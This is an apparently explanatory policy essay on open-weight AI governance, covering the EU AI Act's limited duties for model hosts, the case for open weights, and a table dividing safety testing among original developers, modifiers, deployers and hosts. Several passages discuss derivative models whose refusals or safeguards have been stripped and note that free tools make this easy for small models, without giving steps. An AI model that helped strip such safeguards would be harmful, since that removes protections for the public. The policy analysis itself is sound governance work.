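The AI Act places few duties on the host. In the Commission's example, a company that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. Someone who uploads a stripped model as a hobby may not be a provider either, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's rules for models may therefore not require anyone to test a dangerous derivative, even if thousands of people download it.

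### The case for open weights

Any duty placed on modifiers or hosts also affects people who use open models for good reasons. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to keep patient records on site. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves. Security teams can study an attack without sending sensitive code to a supplier that might refuse to help or cut off their access. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread the power to build, examine and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries.

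Open weights are also a safety measure, because they let outsiders check a developer's claims, look inside the network and repeat one another's experiments. Much of the research on how fine-tuning changes a model needed access that developers of closed models seldom give. If only developers could do this work, the public would have to trust them to report the weaknesses of their own products.

Defenders of open weights can also point out that strict rules would mostly burden the wrong people, because universities and small charities would file reports while criminals who remove a model's refusals would not. If a person spent two hours reading the answers of each of the 624,000 recorded derivatives, the work would take about 1.2 million hours, or nearly 700 years of full-time work, and most of those models have few users or none. Making the original developer pay for any harm done with a modified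 copy would be harsher still. No developer can control what strangers do with a file, so such a rule could unintentionally end the release of capable open models.

Finally, the case for withholding an open model depends on how much harm its release would add. If a similar model is already available, withholding another protects hardly anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Tse and colleagues cite, accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the extra risk. Removing stripped models from one site may also achieve little when free tools can recreate them.

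These arguments are convincing against a general duty to test every derivative and against unlimited liability for original developers, but they are weaker against testing before release. Publishing weights can't be undone, and a developer can check what a stripped or retrained copy could do without depriving the hospital, the charity or the independent researcher of anything. Testing may lead the developer to withhold a model, which is a real loss, but this should happen only when there is evidence of serious danger.

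Taking down a model whose safeguards have been removed adds more protection when the model is large. Free tools make it easy to remove a small model's safeguards at home, so taking down a ready-made copy does little. The largest models are much harder to modify, so a ready-made version saves its users more work. A host that can examine only a few models should therefore start with derivatives of the most capable originals.

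### Dividing the work

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, model developers, adapters, hosting services and application makers each need their own safety procedures, and developers should retest after any material change in training data, training method, design, tools or form of release. The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. It is voluntary, and one of its two authors sells models, but its list of triggers is a useful alternative to basing retesting on the amount of computation used. A modifier knows before any testing whether the model has new data or new tools, so this kind of rule avoids the circularity of one based on behaviour.

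No single party can do all the testing well. The original developer has the most expertise and the only chance to act before release, but has never seen the hospital's data. The hospital knows its patients but can't be expected to run a million-dollar simulation of an attacker. The host sees thousands of models but knows almost nothing about how people use them. A reasonable division gives each party the tests it has the information and control to run.

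| Party | What it is well placed to do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Carry out worst-case fine-tuning before release; publish test prompts, settings and results that others can reuse | Foresee every use, or correct copies that people have downloaded |
| Modifier | Compare the derivative with the original; record its parent, training data and any change to its safeguards | Establish the worst that other people could make from the original |
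| Deployer | Test the complete system in its own languages and setting; monitor it in use | Repair a model whose weights it doesn't control |
| Host | Require a named parent and clear labels; examine popular derivatives of highly capable models; remove those offered for attacks | Test millions of models, or control copies elsewhere |

One organisation often has several of these roles. A hospital that fine-tunes a model and uses it is both modifier and deployer, and a company with a fine-tuning service may be developer, modifier and host at once. Such an organisation should carry out the duties of every role it has. A hospital that buys a finished system can reasonably expect the seller to have compared the model with the original model, but the hospital still has to test the system on its own wards.

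A modifier's obligations should depend on what the model is for, how many people will use it and how capable the original is. A student's private experiment needs no report. A company that sells a fine-tuned model to clinics should have to show how the model compares with the original, however few tokens it trained on. Someone who publishes a highly capable model with its refusals removed should at least label it clearly and accept that the host may restrict access. The amount of computation used can still determine who has to write a model-maker's documentation, which is mostly about training data and design, but it is a poor way to determine who has to test for harm, because some of the most harmful modifications take very little.

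The hardest cases are modifiers who hide their identity or intend harm, because no testing duty will be effective against them. The practical protections are the original developer's and host's decisions about what to release and distribute, respectively, and the ordinary criminal law on what people do with the modified model.
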